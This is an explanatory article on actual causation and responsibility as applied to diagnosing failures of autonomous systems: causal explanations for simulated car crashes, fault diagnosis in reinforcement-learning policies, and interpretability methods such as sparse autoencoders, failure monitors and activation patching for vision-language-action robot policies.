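Under the law's standard test, A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. According to the parallel model, Tuesday's overrun would not have happened but for the soft braking. If a dry floor would also have prevented it, the wet floor passes the test too. The but-for test can therefore pick out several causes of one event, and it doesn't rank them.

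The but-for test gives the wrong answer when there is a backup cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy had not thrown, so neither throw passes the test, even though Suzy's rock broke the bottle.

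Suppose a robot's policy releases the brake too early and the robot rolls over the line, but a faulty timer would have released the brake a second later anyway. Fixing only one of these faults would not have prevented the failure. An engineer who counts a fault as a cause only if the failure would not have happened without it would therefore find no cause, and might repair neither.

### Halpern's definition of an actual cause

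Halpern's solution is to hold the backup at what it actually did. Let X be the suspected cause and x its value in the actual run. X = x is an actual cause of the failure if it meets three conditions:

1. Factuality: X had the value x, and the failure happened.
2. Dependence under a contingency: there is a set W of other variables, possibly empty, such that changing X would have prevented the failure if the variables in W had kept their actual values.
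3. Minimality: if X is a group of variables, no smaller part of the group meets the first two conditions.

Without the third condition, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing could together count as the cause of a fire. The but-for test is the special case in which W is empty and X is a single variable.

To apply the definition to the rocks, Halpern uses a model that records whose rock hit the bottle:

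Suzy hits = Suzy throws

Billy hits = Billy throws and Suzy does not hit

bottle shatters = Suzy hits or Billy hits

Billy's rock did not hit, so we hold "Billy hits" at "no". If we then cancel Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Cancelling Billy's throw never saves the bottle, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values, because Suzy's rock did hit. For the robot, the investigator holds "the timer released the brake" at "no". If the early release is then cancelled, the robot stays behind the line, so the policy's action is a cause.

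Earlier versions of the definition also allowed contingencies that never occurred, which led to odd results. In one of Halpern's examples, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C kills a prisoner with a different gun. The original version counted A's loading as a cause of the death because it allowed a contingency in which B shoots and C doesn't. The modified definition rules this out because B and C must either keep their actual behaviour or follow the model's equations.

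Some failures involve two faults, either of which would have been enough to produce the failure. In an earlier example, a worn brake and a faulty distance sensor could each cause an overrun. In a run with both faults, repairing only one would not have prevented the overrun, so neither fault is a cause by itself. The two together are the cause, and Halpern calls each one part of a cause. If the overrun had needed both faults, each would have been a cause on its own. An engineer can use this distinction to tell whether preventing that overrun required both repairs or only one.

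### Grading the causes

The definition only sorts factors into causes and non-causes. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree of responsibility. If someone wins an election 11–0, each supporter is less responsible for the victory than if the result had been 6–5. Ko (2026), in *From Concepts to Actual Causes*, states the measure for the modified definition as

responsibility = 1/k

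where k is the smallest number of variables that we must change or hold fixed to make the outcome depend on the factor in question. A factor that is not part of any cause has a responsibility of 0.

| Factor | What we change or hold fixed | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| One fault, when the overrun needed both | That fault | 1 |
| One fault, when either was enough | Both faults | 1/2 |
| Suzy's throw | Her throw changes, Billy's miss stays fixed | 1/2 |
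| One vote in a 6–5 win | That vote | 1 |
| One vote in an 11–0 win | Six votes | 1/6 |

When both faults were necessary for an overrun, each has a responsibility of 1, so these numbers are not shares of a total. A company would need a further rule to use them to divide a repair bill.

Chockler and Halpern define blame as the average responsibility over the situations that a person considers possible. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the example of a group of marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. A marksman who wrongly believes that he has it bears full blame by his own estimate, although his responsibility is 0. An investigator who is unsure about the replay can use the same calculation. If the model's only variables are the braking and the overrun, the soft braking has a responsibility of 1 when hard braking would have prevented the overrun and 0 when it would not.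 Its average responsibility after an overrun is therefore the probability of necessity, which the coin-toss test placed between 0.375 and 1.

There is some evidence that the measure resembles human judgement. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado on how people assign responsibility to members of a group. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted participants' answers better than a simple counterfactual model did. But the factor with the highest responsibility may not be the best one to repair, since the measure doesn't account for the cost of repairs or how often each fault recurs.

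Finding causes can also take a lot of computation. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Checking one contingency is quick, but the number of contingencies doubles with each added variable. A scene with 19 obstacles has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 subsets to consider.

### Which obstacles made the car crash?

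*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech et al., 2026) applies these ideas to simulated cars steered by neural networks. The method treats the network as a black box, so it needs only a simulator that can rerun a crash with some obstacles removed. Nothing in the simulation may be random except the scene. Each obstacle is a variable with two values, present or absent, and the outcome is whether the car still crashes at the same obstacle.

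They distinguish two kinds of explanation. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track. A necessary explanation is a minimal set whose removal from the original scene avoids that crash. In their example, the car hits obstacle 6:

| Change to the scene | Does the original crash still happen? |
|---|---|
| Keep only 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
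| Keep only 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Remove only 3 | Yes |
| Remove 1 and 3 | No |
| Keep only 1 and 3 | No |

An engineer who wants more examples of the failure can keep obstacles 3, 5 and 6 in place and vary the rest. But removing obstacle 3 alone would not prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 would still lead to it. Removing both obstacles 1 and 3 prevents the crash, and since neither removal works alone, each has a responsibility of 1/2. Removing obstacle 6 also avoids this crash, but only because it is the obstacle the car hits.

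A necessary explanation is an actual cause under Halpern's definition. No obstacle affects another, so holding the remaining obstacles at their actual values means leaving them where they were. But the model doesn't record what the car did on the way. It therefore doesn't distinguish obstacle 1 from obstacle 3, even if obstacle 3 made the car swerve and obstacle 1 would have done so only if obstacle 3 had been absent. To distinguish them, the model would need a variable for which obstacle caused the swerve, just as the rock example needs variables for whose rock hit.

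Acting on the explanation may also replace one crash with another, because the definition requires only that the car no longer fail in the same way. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) shows a scene in which removing an obstacle moved the crash elsewhere on the track. Before acting on a necessary explanation, an engineer should check that the car would reach the end of the track with the change in place.

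### Searching without trying every subset

Yaacov and colleagues' algorithm uses rough estimates of responsibility to decide which obstacles to remove first:

1. Run the crash scene and list the obstacles that the car observed and that an engineer could move.
2. Remove random groups of these obstacles and simulate each altered scene.
3. Keep the groups whose removal changed the outcome, and discard any that contain a smaller successful group.
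4. Give each obstacle a score of 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining group that contains it.
5. Remove the highest-scoring obstacle, then the top two, then the top three, until the outcome changes.
6. Search within the removed group for a smaller one that also works.

If the random groups in step 2 included one with obstacles 1, 3 and 4 and another with only 1 and 3, step 3 would discard the larger group. Obstacles 1 and 3 would each score 1/2, and obstacle 4 would score 0 unless it belonged to another successful group.

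The algorithm always returns a valid explanation if removing every movable obstacle avoids the crash. Poor estimates only make the search longer. However, the algorithm may not find every explanation, and a smaller one may exist among the obstacles it did not remove.

The experiments used two driving simulators, the simple LiteRacer and the more detailed MetaDrive. They covered 15 kinds of track, with 100 crashes on each and 15 to 19 obstacles per scene. The obstacle that the car hit could not be removed, which ruled out the trivial explanation that the car crashed because that obstacle was there. The baseline was an exhaustive search that tried small groups of obstacles first. Performance was measured by the number of simulation runs, including 50 for estimating responsibility.

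The guided search needed fewer runs on average than the exhaustive search in all 75 combinations of track and obstacle count, but the difference varied widely. On one LiteRacer track with 18 obstacles, it averaged 97 runs instead of 447. On the curved MetaDrive track with 19 obstacles, it averaged 324 instead of 340. On another LiteRacer track, the guided search still needed 2,305 runs, compared with 3,169 for the exhaustive search.

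Guidance can add more runs than it saves in small scenes. Elimelech and colleagues used an earlier version to find sufficient explanations for 32 crashes. With 15 obstacles and 200 random samples, guidance cut the median number of runs from 1,152 to 399. With six obstacles, it raised the median from 64 to 237, because the samples alone outnumbered the possible subsets of obstacles.

### Does a necessary explanation help to avoid the crash?

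In a second evaluation, Yaacov and colleagues looked for a scene close to the original in which the failure no longer occurs. Their method spends a third of its simulation runs finding necessary explanations and the rest moving only the obstacles that those explanations include. They compared it with random changes to the scene and with DeCaF, which learns a model of the car's behaviour from passing and failing runs and uses it to search for a similar scene in which the car passes.

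With a budget of 400 runs, their method and random search both succeeded in every LiteRacer scene, while DeCaF missed some. No method was perfect across MetaDrive, but the one based on necessary explanations had the highest success rate in every setting.

The differences are easier to see with only 100 runs. These are the MetaDrive success rates, averaged over the five obstacle counts:

| Track | Necessary explanations | DeCaF | Random search |
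|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 87% | 59% | 74% |
| Straight | 74% | 27% | 38% |
| Mixed | 80% | 54% | 60% |

The advantage did not hold in every setting. With 300 runs, random search did better on the curved track with 18 obstacles, at 90% compared with 85%. Each rate covers only 20 scenes, so the gap is a single scene.

The method also found solutions closer to the original scene. Over 400 runs on the mixed MetaDrive track with 19 obstacles, the average distance between the original and altered scenes was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for DeCaF and 0.29 for random search. Part of this advantage may come from moving only a few obstacles at a time. A random search limited to equally small groups would show how much the causal explanation contributes.

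Yaacov and colleagues describe the task as finding a scene in which the car passes, but they measure success by whether the car avoids the original failure. A car that missed obstacle 6 and hit obstacle 7 might therefore count as a success. The results are good evidence that necessary explanations make it more efficient to search for ways to avoid a particular crash, but not that they make the car safer.

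### Was the policy or the machine at fault?

Removing obstacles can't reveal a broken steering motor, because the simulated car always carries out the controller's commands. *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) addresses the case in which the machine does something other than what its policy chose. In the experiments, a fault is a rule that replaces some of the policy's chosen actions with others. For instance, the rule might turn every hard-braking command into soft braking. Diagnosis means finding which actions were not executed as chosen.

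The investigator needs the policy, a simulator of the healthy machine and a record of the run. If the record is unlikely enough under the policy and the simulator, something has gone wrong. The investigator then diagnoses the failure by finding actions that, if assumed to be faulty, make the record plausible again. These may be all actions of one type, such as hard braking, or only those taken in a particular state, such as hard braking at high speed.

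How much a diagnosis explains depends on what the investigator knows about faults. With a weak fault model, the investigator knows only how the healthy machine behaves, and can say that hard braking isn't working normally. That may be enough for a technician who will replace the brake anyway. A strong fault model also describes how each fault behaves, so the diagnosis can specify that the machine braked softly when it was supposed to brake hard.

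Natan and colleagues set out five assumptions that make the problem easier or harder:

| | Easier | Harder | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Deterministic | Random | A healthy action can have several results |
| Policy | Deterministic | Random | The state doesn't reveal which action the policy chose |
| Faults | Persistent | Intermittent | Each step may or may not have been faulty |
| Record of the run | Every state | Some states missing | The investigator must infer the gaps |
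| Record of each state | Every variable | Some variables missing | Different states look the same |

Logging the policy's commands would remove the second difficulty, since the investigator would no longer have to infer them.

The braking robot shows why randomness matters so much. If nothing varied from run to run, a hard stop would always end 8 cm before the line and a soft stop 3 cm before it. A robot that received a command for hard braking and stopped 3 cm short would reveal the fault in one run. In reality, 25% of hard stops end in an overrun, compared with 40% of soft ones. Suppose the investigator initially puts the chance that the robot turns hard commands into soft braking at 10%. After one overrun following a hard command, that chance rises to only

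(0.1 × 0.40) / (0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.25) = 0.15

A persistent fault would become clear over a few hundred runs, because the overrun rate after hard commands would be 40% instead of 25%. If the fault occurred in only a fifth of runs, the rate would be 28%, a difference five times smaller, and the investigator would need about 25 times as many runs to measure it equally well. Even then, the rate would not show which runs had the fault. Within a single run of ten actions, an intermittent fault could be present or absent at each action, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns.

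An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Diagnosing Non-Intermittent Anomalies in Reinforcement Learning Policy Executions* (2024), dealt with persistent faults under deterministic policies and environments. To support work on the harder cases, Natan and colleagues provide a benchmark of faulty runs in seven standard environments:

- Acrobot, CartPole, MountainCar and Taxi, which are deterministic.
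- FrozenLake, Breakout and Pong, which are random.

They defined three faults for CartPole, which has only two actions, and ten for each of the other six environments. They varied the starting state and the chance of a fault at each step, and ran each combination ten times for up to 200 steps. The paper gives 3,000 runs for CartPole and 10,000 for the other six environments, but doesn't state clearly whether the 10,000 is a total or applies to each environment. The ratio of ten faults to three suggests that it applies to each, which would make 63,000 runs altogether. The paper doesn't test a diagnosis algorithm on them, so it is still unknown how well the harder versions can be solved.

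A mismatch with the simulator may come from an error in the simulator rather than a fault in the machine. If the simulator assumes a dry floor and the real one is wet, a healthy brake will seem weak. Even a real fault may not have caused the failure, since the robot might have overrun with a perfect brake. To find out, the investigator has to replay the run with every action executed as chosen and see whether the failure disappears. The policy may share responsibility. If the policy started a stop too late and a fault weakened the brake, and correcting either problem would have prevented the overrun, each is a cause with a responsibility of 1.

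### Do the answers depend on how the investigator draws the model?

Critics can object that actual causation reflects the investigator's choices as much as the facts. In one of Halpern's own examples, the choice of variables determines whether an event counts as a cause. An engineer flips a railway switch, so a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives either way. If the model has one variable for the train's track, flipping the switch is not a cause of its arrival. If the model has separate variables for "went left" and "went right", we can hold "went left" at "no" and undo the flip. The train then takes neither track and never arrives, so flipping the switch is a cause.

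The possible values of the variables matter as well. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, analyse a crash that removing any one of five obstacles would have avoided. All five therefore have a responsibility of 1. The researchers then allow obstacles to move as well as disappear, and define responsibility as

1 / (1 + d)

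where d is the size of the smallest change that alters the outcome and involves that obstacle. The five obstacles now score about 0.90, 0.66, 0.55, 0.38 and 0.36. The top three are also the ones that reproduce the crash by themselves. Rankings of this kind usually led to sufficient explanations in fewer simulation runs than rankings based on removal alone, which is a practical reason to prefer them. But they depend on how the investigator measures distance, and that is another choice.

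Elimelech and colleagues make three such choices openly. They treat the track's shape as fixed, so a sharp bend can never be a cause. They leave obstacles that the car never observed out of the explanations. They let the user define which crashes count as the same failure. If every crash counted as the same, a set of obstacles that made the car crash elsewhere on the track could pass as an explanation of the original crash.

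Halpern considers this dependence an advantage, because the variables reflect what the investigator wants to know. If a match and a lightning strike were each enough to start a fire, both can be causes in a model that includes how the fire started, because each affected how it started. This reply is convincing when the added variables describe recorded facts, such as whose rock hit or whether the timer released the brake. It is weaker for the railway, where both models describe the same journey correctly but give different causes.

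Another reply is to restrict which imagined situations count. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern argues that structural equations alone are not enough and adds a theory of what normally happens. Under a rule he later developed with Hitchcock, an investigator may use an imagined situation only if it is at least as normal as the actual one. A train that fails to go left when the switch points left is less normal than what happened, so flipping the switch no longer counts as a cause. Ko raises a similar concern about applying the definition to a network's components, because holding backups fixed can create combinations the policy would never produce.

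But someone must then decide what is normal. Suppose the policy nearly always brakes softly on wet floors, while the operating manual requires hard braking there. If "normal" means usual, hard braking on a wet floor is less normal than Tuesday's soft braking, so the rule prevents the soft braking from counting as a cause. If "normal" means following the manual, the soft braking can count. Accident investigators usually have written specifications, so they don't need to invent a standard for the case. They should still state which standard they use, because a policy can fail in situations that the manual does not cover.

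Halpern says that the most anyone can show is that a definition is useful, and does not claim to have found the one correct definition. Investigators can reduce the problem by reporting the results of the interventions along with the causes they name. Under any definition, the original crash disappears when obstacles 1 and 3 are removed, but not when only obstacle 3 is removed, so investigators who disagree about which obstacle to call the cause can still agree on which ones to move.

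## Can the fault be found inside the policy's network?

If soft braking caused Tuesday's overrun, the engineer still has to decide what to repair. Ko points out that retraining a whole model is costly and may leave the fault in place, so it would help to know which part of the network produced the soft braking. An engineer can record every number the network computes and, in a simulator, change any of them while the robot runs. But a large policy computes millions of numbers at each step, and hardly any of them has a clear meaning by itself.

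Most recent research on this problem concerns vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the black bowl on the plate", into robot motions. OpenVLA is a language model that outputs actions the same way it outputs words. π0.5 joins a vision-language network (the backbone) to a smaller network (the action expert) that generates the motion. Both work on tokens, which are patches of an image, pieces of the instruction or parts of the upcoming action. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token.

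### Sparse autoencoders, patching and steering

A quantity such as the gripper's distance from the bowl is usually spread over many numbers in an activation, and each number carries parts of many quantities. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate them. It learns a large set of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

activation ≈ constant + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + …

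Here uᵢ is the direction of feature i, and αᵢ, which can't be negative, measures how strongly the feature is on. Training minimises

squared rebuilding error + λ × (α₁ + α₂ + …)

The second term keeps most features off. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). It can rebuild the activation (0.71, 0.71) from the third feature at strength 1, or from the first two at strength 0.71 each. Both are exact, but the strengths add up to 1 for the single feature and 1.42 for the pair, so training favours the single feature. Using fewer features usually makes activations easier to interpret, but the policy may have combined the other two.

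Activation patching copies activations recorded in one run into another run. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, or clamps a feature at a fixed strength, to see how the behaviour changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* found activation directions linked to the speed and direction of movement, and used them to change the behaviour of OpenVLA and a relative of π0.5 in simulation and on a physical arm. These tools come from research on language models, and *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* cautions that findings from that research do not carry over trivially, partly because VLA policies have more varied inputs and outputs.

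### How MIND describes a failure

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, present a method called MIND that detects a failing run and reports which features were behaving unusually. It works as follows:

1. Record activations during successful and failed runs, and fit a sparse autoencoder to every token separately. For OpenVLA, it has 16,384 features, of which 40 to 50 are on at a typical token.
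2. Before looking at any feature, fix a list of concepts. State concepts describe the situation, such as "bowl grasped", and decision concepts describe the coming action, such as "gripper closing next".
3. Name a feature after a concept if the concept is true in at least 90% of the feature's firings (precision) and the feature fires in at least 5% of the cases where the concept is true (recall). The feature must also have fired at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, choose the one with the highest recall.
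4. Repeat the test on held-out runs, without changing the name.
5. For decision concepts, clamp the feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded strength during new runs, and check whether the arm moves as the name predicts.
6. While the robot works, calculate a failure score from the named features, and raise an alarm if the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row.
7. Split the score by concept, and have a language model turn the result into a short note.

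The score depends on whether each feature is on now, how much of the time it was on over three recent periods, and how often it switched on and off. With these measurements written as z₁, z₂ and so on, the score is

score = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

and each measurement contributes

wⱼ × (zⱼ − average of zⱼ in successful runs)

Suppose the feature for "gripper closing next" has a weight of 3 and was on in 80% of recent frames, compared with 20% of frames in successful runs. It adds 3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.8 to the score. Suppose also that the feature for "bowl grasped" has a weight of −2 and was never on in recent frames, compared with 60% of frames in successful runs. It adds −2 × (0 − 0.6) = 1.2. If nothing else changed, the first feature would account for 60% of the rise in the score and the second for 40%.

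Ahmed and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes short of a bowl. An observer can't tell from the robot's behavior whether the policy estimated the bowl's position wrongly or closed the gripper too early. If the feature for closing is on while the feature for "gripper near bowl" is off, MIND reports that the policy closed the gripper too early.

The names were fairly robust. On OpenVLA, features for both states and decisions kept their names in held-out runs, which included new starting positions and a task that no part of MIND had used. None of the alternatives tested with the same rule, including single neurons and the features of an untrained copy of the policy, produced a name that held up.

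### Clamping a feature in a running policy

In OpenVLA, clamping one feature moved the arm in the way the feature's name described for 12 of 14 motion concepts. For those 12, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, and for concepts that were directions of travel, the arm ended 5 to 22 cm further that way after 20 steps. Clamping other features by the same rule, or adding a random direction of equal size, never raised the share by more than 8 percentage points. The effect was weaker for the other two concepts, which both involved downward movement. Their shares rose from 34% to 68% and from 35% to 54%.

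In π0.5, clamping a feature named for movement along +x lowered the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, whereas clamping random features left it at 48%. The feature was on when the arm was about to move along +x, but strengthening it pushed the arm the other way. Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversal with directions they had fitted directly to the labels, so they attribute it to how π0.5 encodes its decisions and not to a mistake in the naming. An investigator therefore cannot safely infer a feature's effect from its name, because a feature can predict an action almost perfectly and still make that action less likely when strengthened.

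### How well the alarm works

Ahmed and colleagues compared MIND's monitor with one that used the full activations, without named features. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Policy and task | Named features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 |
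| OpenVLA, object tasks | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| π0.5, simulation | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| π0.5, physical robot, stove | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| π0.5, physical robot, cups | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The two monitors tied on π0.5 in simulation, since the difference between 0.991 and 0.988 is well within the margin of error. However, MIND's monitor raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs, compared with 6% for the other monitor, and its median delay after a run went wrong was 10 steps, compared with 25. The LingBot-VLA scores are low partly because the monitors received only the opening frames of each run, and most of the failures in lifting the pot came later.

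The physical robot, an arm with a humanlike hand, had to place a pot and its lid on a stove or stack two cups inside a third. It failed in 11 of 19 stove runs and 14 of 22 cup runs. The margins of error for the scores in the table include chance performance. The researchers had specified several monitors beforehand, and the best of these scored 0.84 on the stove task, with a margin of error from 0.64 to 1.00. It caught 8 of the 11 failures with one false alarm. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the short records, since the operator stopped a failing robot after about two seconds. They have not yet clamped features on the physical robot.

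The notes were much less accurate than the alarms in simulation. They identified the type of failure correctly in 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, while a simple rule applied to the same record got 16 right. On the stove task, they were right for 3 of the 8 failures that could be scored. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the list of concepts, which does not cover the task stages that distinguish types of failure.

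### Why a share of the alarm is not a cause

In one OpenVLA failure, the alarm came 32 steps after the run had gone wrong. Features that are active in every ordinary frame had become inactive, which accounted for 32% of the alarm score. The decision to close the gripper accounted for 30%, and a forward movement for 13%. These percentages are exact shares of the score, but the score measures how closely a run resembles earlier failures. A large share therefore shows that a feature is a good predictor of failure, but doesn't show that it caused this one.

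The distinction matters especially for MIND because all the failed frames it trains on come after the run has started to go wrong, so some of the warning signs will be consequences of the failure. For example, once the gripper has dropped the bowl, the feature for "bowl grasped" should switch off. The inactive feature predicts failure very well, but clamping it on would not put the bowl back in the gripper.

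The clamping test is stronger evidence because it changes the feature and measures the effect. But it covers only decision concepts, and it shows what a feature can do when forced far above its usual strength. To learn whether a feature caused a particular failure, an engineer would have to replay that run with the feature at a strength typical of successful runs and see whether the robot completed the task. Ahmed and colleagues do not report this test.

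It is also risky to conclude much from a feature that stays off. The naming rule allows a feature to miss up to 95% of the cases in which its concept is true. On the physical robot, a simple classifier could read every concept from the policy's activations in held-out runs, although only some of the concepts had a named feature. When a concept's feature never came on, the notes describe the concept as something the policy did not represent. It would be safer to write that the feature did not fire, since the policy may have carried the information in another form. The same problem affects the bowl example, where the diagnosis of an early decision depends on the "gripper near bowl" feature staying off.

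### Are most of these features memorised?

MIND's explanations are useful only if the features mean the same thing in new situations, and an earlier study casts doubt on this. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) classifies features as general if they respond to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, across many runs, or as memorised if they respond to a few particular training runs or scenes.

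| Policy and training data | General features | Share memorised |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO (40 simulated tasks) | 188 of 7,175 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID (varied real-world tasks) | 719 of 6,649 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO (10 tasks) | 42 of 9,389 | 99.6% |

The researchers did not inspect all these features by hand. They labelled 30 for each dataset, half general and half memorised, and fitted a classifier to four statistics. For LIBERO, the classifier was:

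log-odds of general = −4.20 + 1.89 × onsets + 1.80 × coverage + 0.52 × strength − 0.36 × duration

Onsets is the number of times the feature switches on in a run where it appears, and coverage is the share of runs in which it appears. Strength is its average peak, and duration is the fraction of the run for which it stays on.

This formula penalises features that switch on only once. One feature was on at the start of 73% of runs, whatever the scene, apparently because the arm was in its home position. It switched on once per run, with a strength of 0.037 and a duration of 0.127, giving log-odds of −1.02, or a 27% chance of being general. Even if it had appeared in every run, the chance would have been only 37%. In DROID, a feature for grasping many kinds of lid was also classed as memorised. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that they probably undercount general features, and recommend using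 the figures to compare policies and datasets. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses these four statistics and adds three others to compare VLA policies with world action models, which also predict future observations.

Ahmed and colleagues object that the result depends on the method. Swann and colleagues averaged the activations of all the tokens at each time step before fitting the autoencoder, and people then named the features by looking at the runs in which they fired. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) provide some independent support for the objection to averaging. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, they replaced a policy's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions and let the robot continue. π0.5 succeeded in 81% of runs with separate tokens but only 3% with averaged tokens, so averaging had removed information that the policy needed. However, another policy, SmolVLA, performed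 about equally well either way, and a third, X-VLA, did better with averaged tokens.

But MIND's own counts do not show that most features are general. On OpenVLA, at most 59 of the 16,384 features in a dictionary, or about 0.4%, kept a name at new starting positions. Swann and colleagues classed about 0.4% of OpenVLA's features as general. The two figures measure different things, because MIND leaves a general feature unnamed if it matches no concept on its list. Still, both studies are compatible with a policy that has a few reliable features among thousands that are hard to use.

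Some of those few clearly affect behaviour. When Swann and colleagues strengthened a feature that is normally on just before a grasp, the simulated arm hovered above the object without picking it up. When they strengthened one that is normally on while the arm carries an object, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination. Many other features with an equally clear pattern had little or unpredictable effect. Swann and colleagues explain on their project page that a feature is not guaranteed to correspond to a single human concept, so they treat each interpretation as something to test.

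Memorised features might also help diagnose a failure. If a feature tied to one training kitchen switches on while the robot is failing in a different kitchen, the policy may be repeating a movement it learned in the first. Swann and colleagues suggest a monitor that would warn users in such cases, but they have not built one.

### Replaying one task's activations during another

Grant and colleagues also used patching to study why VLA policies fail when someone moves an object by a few centimetres. They recorded π0.5's activations during task A, then ran the policy on task B in a different scene. At every step, they replaced the activations in the last two layers of the action expert with the recorded ones. Over 1,968 simulated runs, excluding near-ties, the resulting actions were closer to those of task A than to those of task B 99.6% of the time. For two other policies, SmolVLA and GR00T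 N1.5, the figures were only 52% and 57%.

The researchers repeated this on a physical arm. It carried out the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs for one pair of tasks and 18 of 26 for the reverse pair, compared with 1 of 97 control runs. When they moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the patched arm reached for the old position in all 50 runs. Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace, and that this explains why it fails when an object is moved slightly.

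That conclusion seems too strong for this experiment. The last two layers come right before the motor commands, so overwriting them with a recording is almost the same as replaying the recorded commands. The arm would probably have reached for the old position even if the policy normally tracks objects well, and without patching, the physical arm did go to the object's new position. The experiment shows that these layers carry enough information to determine the movement, but it doesn't show that a fault lies there.

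Patching the two parts of a policy separately is more informative. In SmolVLA, patching the action expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while patching the vision-language part made it stall. An investigator could use such a difference to decide where to look first.

Grant and colleagues also switched off single features and found that this had no effect on between 28% and 92% of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the policy. They take this as a sign that several features carry the same information. If so, switching off a feature that caused a failure might change nothing, because another would take its place, just as the faulty timer would have released the robot's brake a second later.

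### What a question about one incident requires

Ko, in a position paper, argues that this is a problem with the questions that interpretability researchers ask more than with their tools. Their methods establish general claims, such as that a policy represents the distance to a person. An incident calls for a singular one, about which components caused this failure and to what degree. Ko writes such a question as a set of four items: the components to change, their new values, the other components to hold fixed, and the result to measure. It is well posed if it meets four conditions:

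- **Temporal scope.** The investigator may change components at any step of the run, because a fault can build up over many steps.
- **Realizability.** Some sequence of observations could produce the new values. Otherwise, the change might prevent the failure merely by making the policy behave abnormally.
- **Searched contingency.** The investigator searches for the backups to hold fixed in each incident, instead of choosing them in advance.
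- **Rollout outcome.** The measured result is whether the failure still happens when the altered run continues to its end.

Ko reviews six families of methods and finds that none meets all four criteria. Patching, for instance, usually changes one step and measures the network's immediate output. Steering can last for a whole run, but it may use values the policy would never produce, and it doesn't hold backups fixed.

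The two main experiments above go further than this in some respects. MIND's clamp and Grant and colleagues' patches both last for many steps, and the patches use values that the policy produced itself, though in another scene. But the clamp sets a feature to 1.5 times its highest recorded strength, which the policy may be unable to reach on its own, and neither experiment searches for backups. Neither experiment tries to make a failed run succeed, so they can't show what caused a particular failure.

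### A robot with a backup

Ko illustrates the conditions with a simulated robot that drives towards a person 2 m away at 1 m/s. The incident occurs if it comes within 0.3 m. The policy sets the acceleration ten times a second, using three components:

acceleration = −2 × h × (1 − s) + g

g = 4 × max(0, 1 − speed)

The hazard signal h is 1 because a person is in view, and it should make the robot brake. The suppressor s blocks this braking while a task is active, and here s is always 1. The drive g speeds the robot up whenever the robot falls below 1 m/s. In the actual run, the robot never slows down, so g stays at 0 and the robot breaches the limit after 1.7 / 1 = 1.7 seconds.

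Looking for concepts inside this policy would reveal that h represents the person, but not why the robot failed to brake. Hiding the person from the camera would make no difference, since s blocks the braking anyway. Patching s gives these results:

| Change | Outcome |
|---|---|
| None | Breach at 1.7 s |
| s = 0 in the first step only | Breach 0.1 s later |
| s = 0 throughout | Breach at 3.3 s |
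| s = 0 throughout, g held at 0 | No breach |

In the second row, the robot brakes at the full 2 m/s² for one step, which lowers its speed to 0.8 m/s. The drive then brings the speed back up, and the robot loses only about 5 cm of progress. An investigator who measured only the braking step would conclude that the patch worked.

In the third row, the brake and the drive work against each other. They balance when 4 × (1 − speed) = 2, at a speed of 0.5 m/s, so the robot still reaches the person, but later. An investigator who looked no further than this row would conclude that the suppressor was not a cause. In the last row, holding the drive at its actual value of 0 lets the robot stop in half a second. The suppressor is therefore an actual cause in Halpern's sense, and its responsibility is 1/2, because the investigator has to change one component and hold another fixed.

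This answer helps with the repair because it shows that the suppressor was at fault and that correcting it alone would not protect the person, so engineers must change the drive as well. But the suppressor's responsibility depends on the strength of the backup. If the brake could deliver 4 m/s² instead of 2, the two forces would balance at a speed of zero, and the robot would stop after about 15 cm with the drive still working. Correcting the suppressor alone would then prevent the breach, and its responsibility would be 1.

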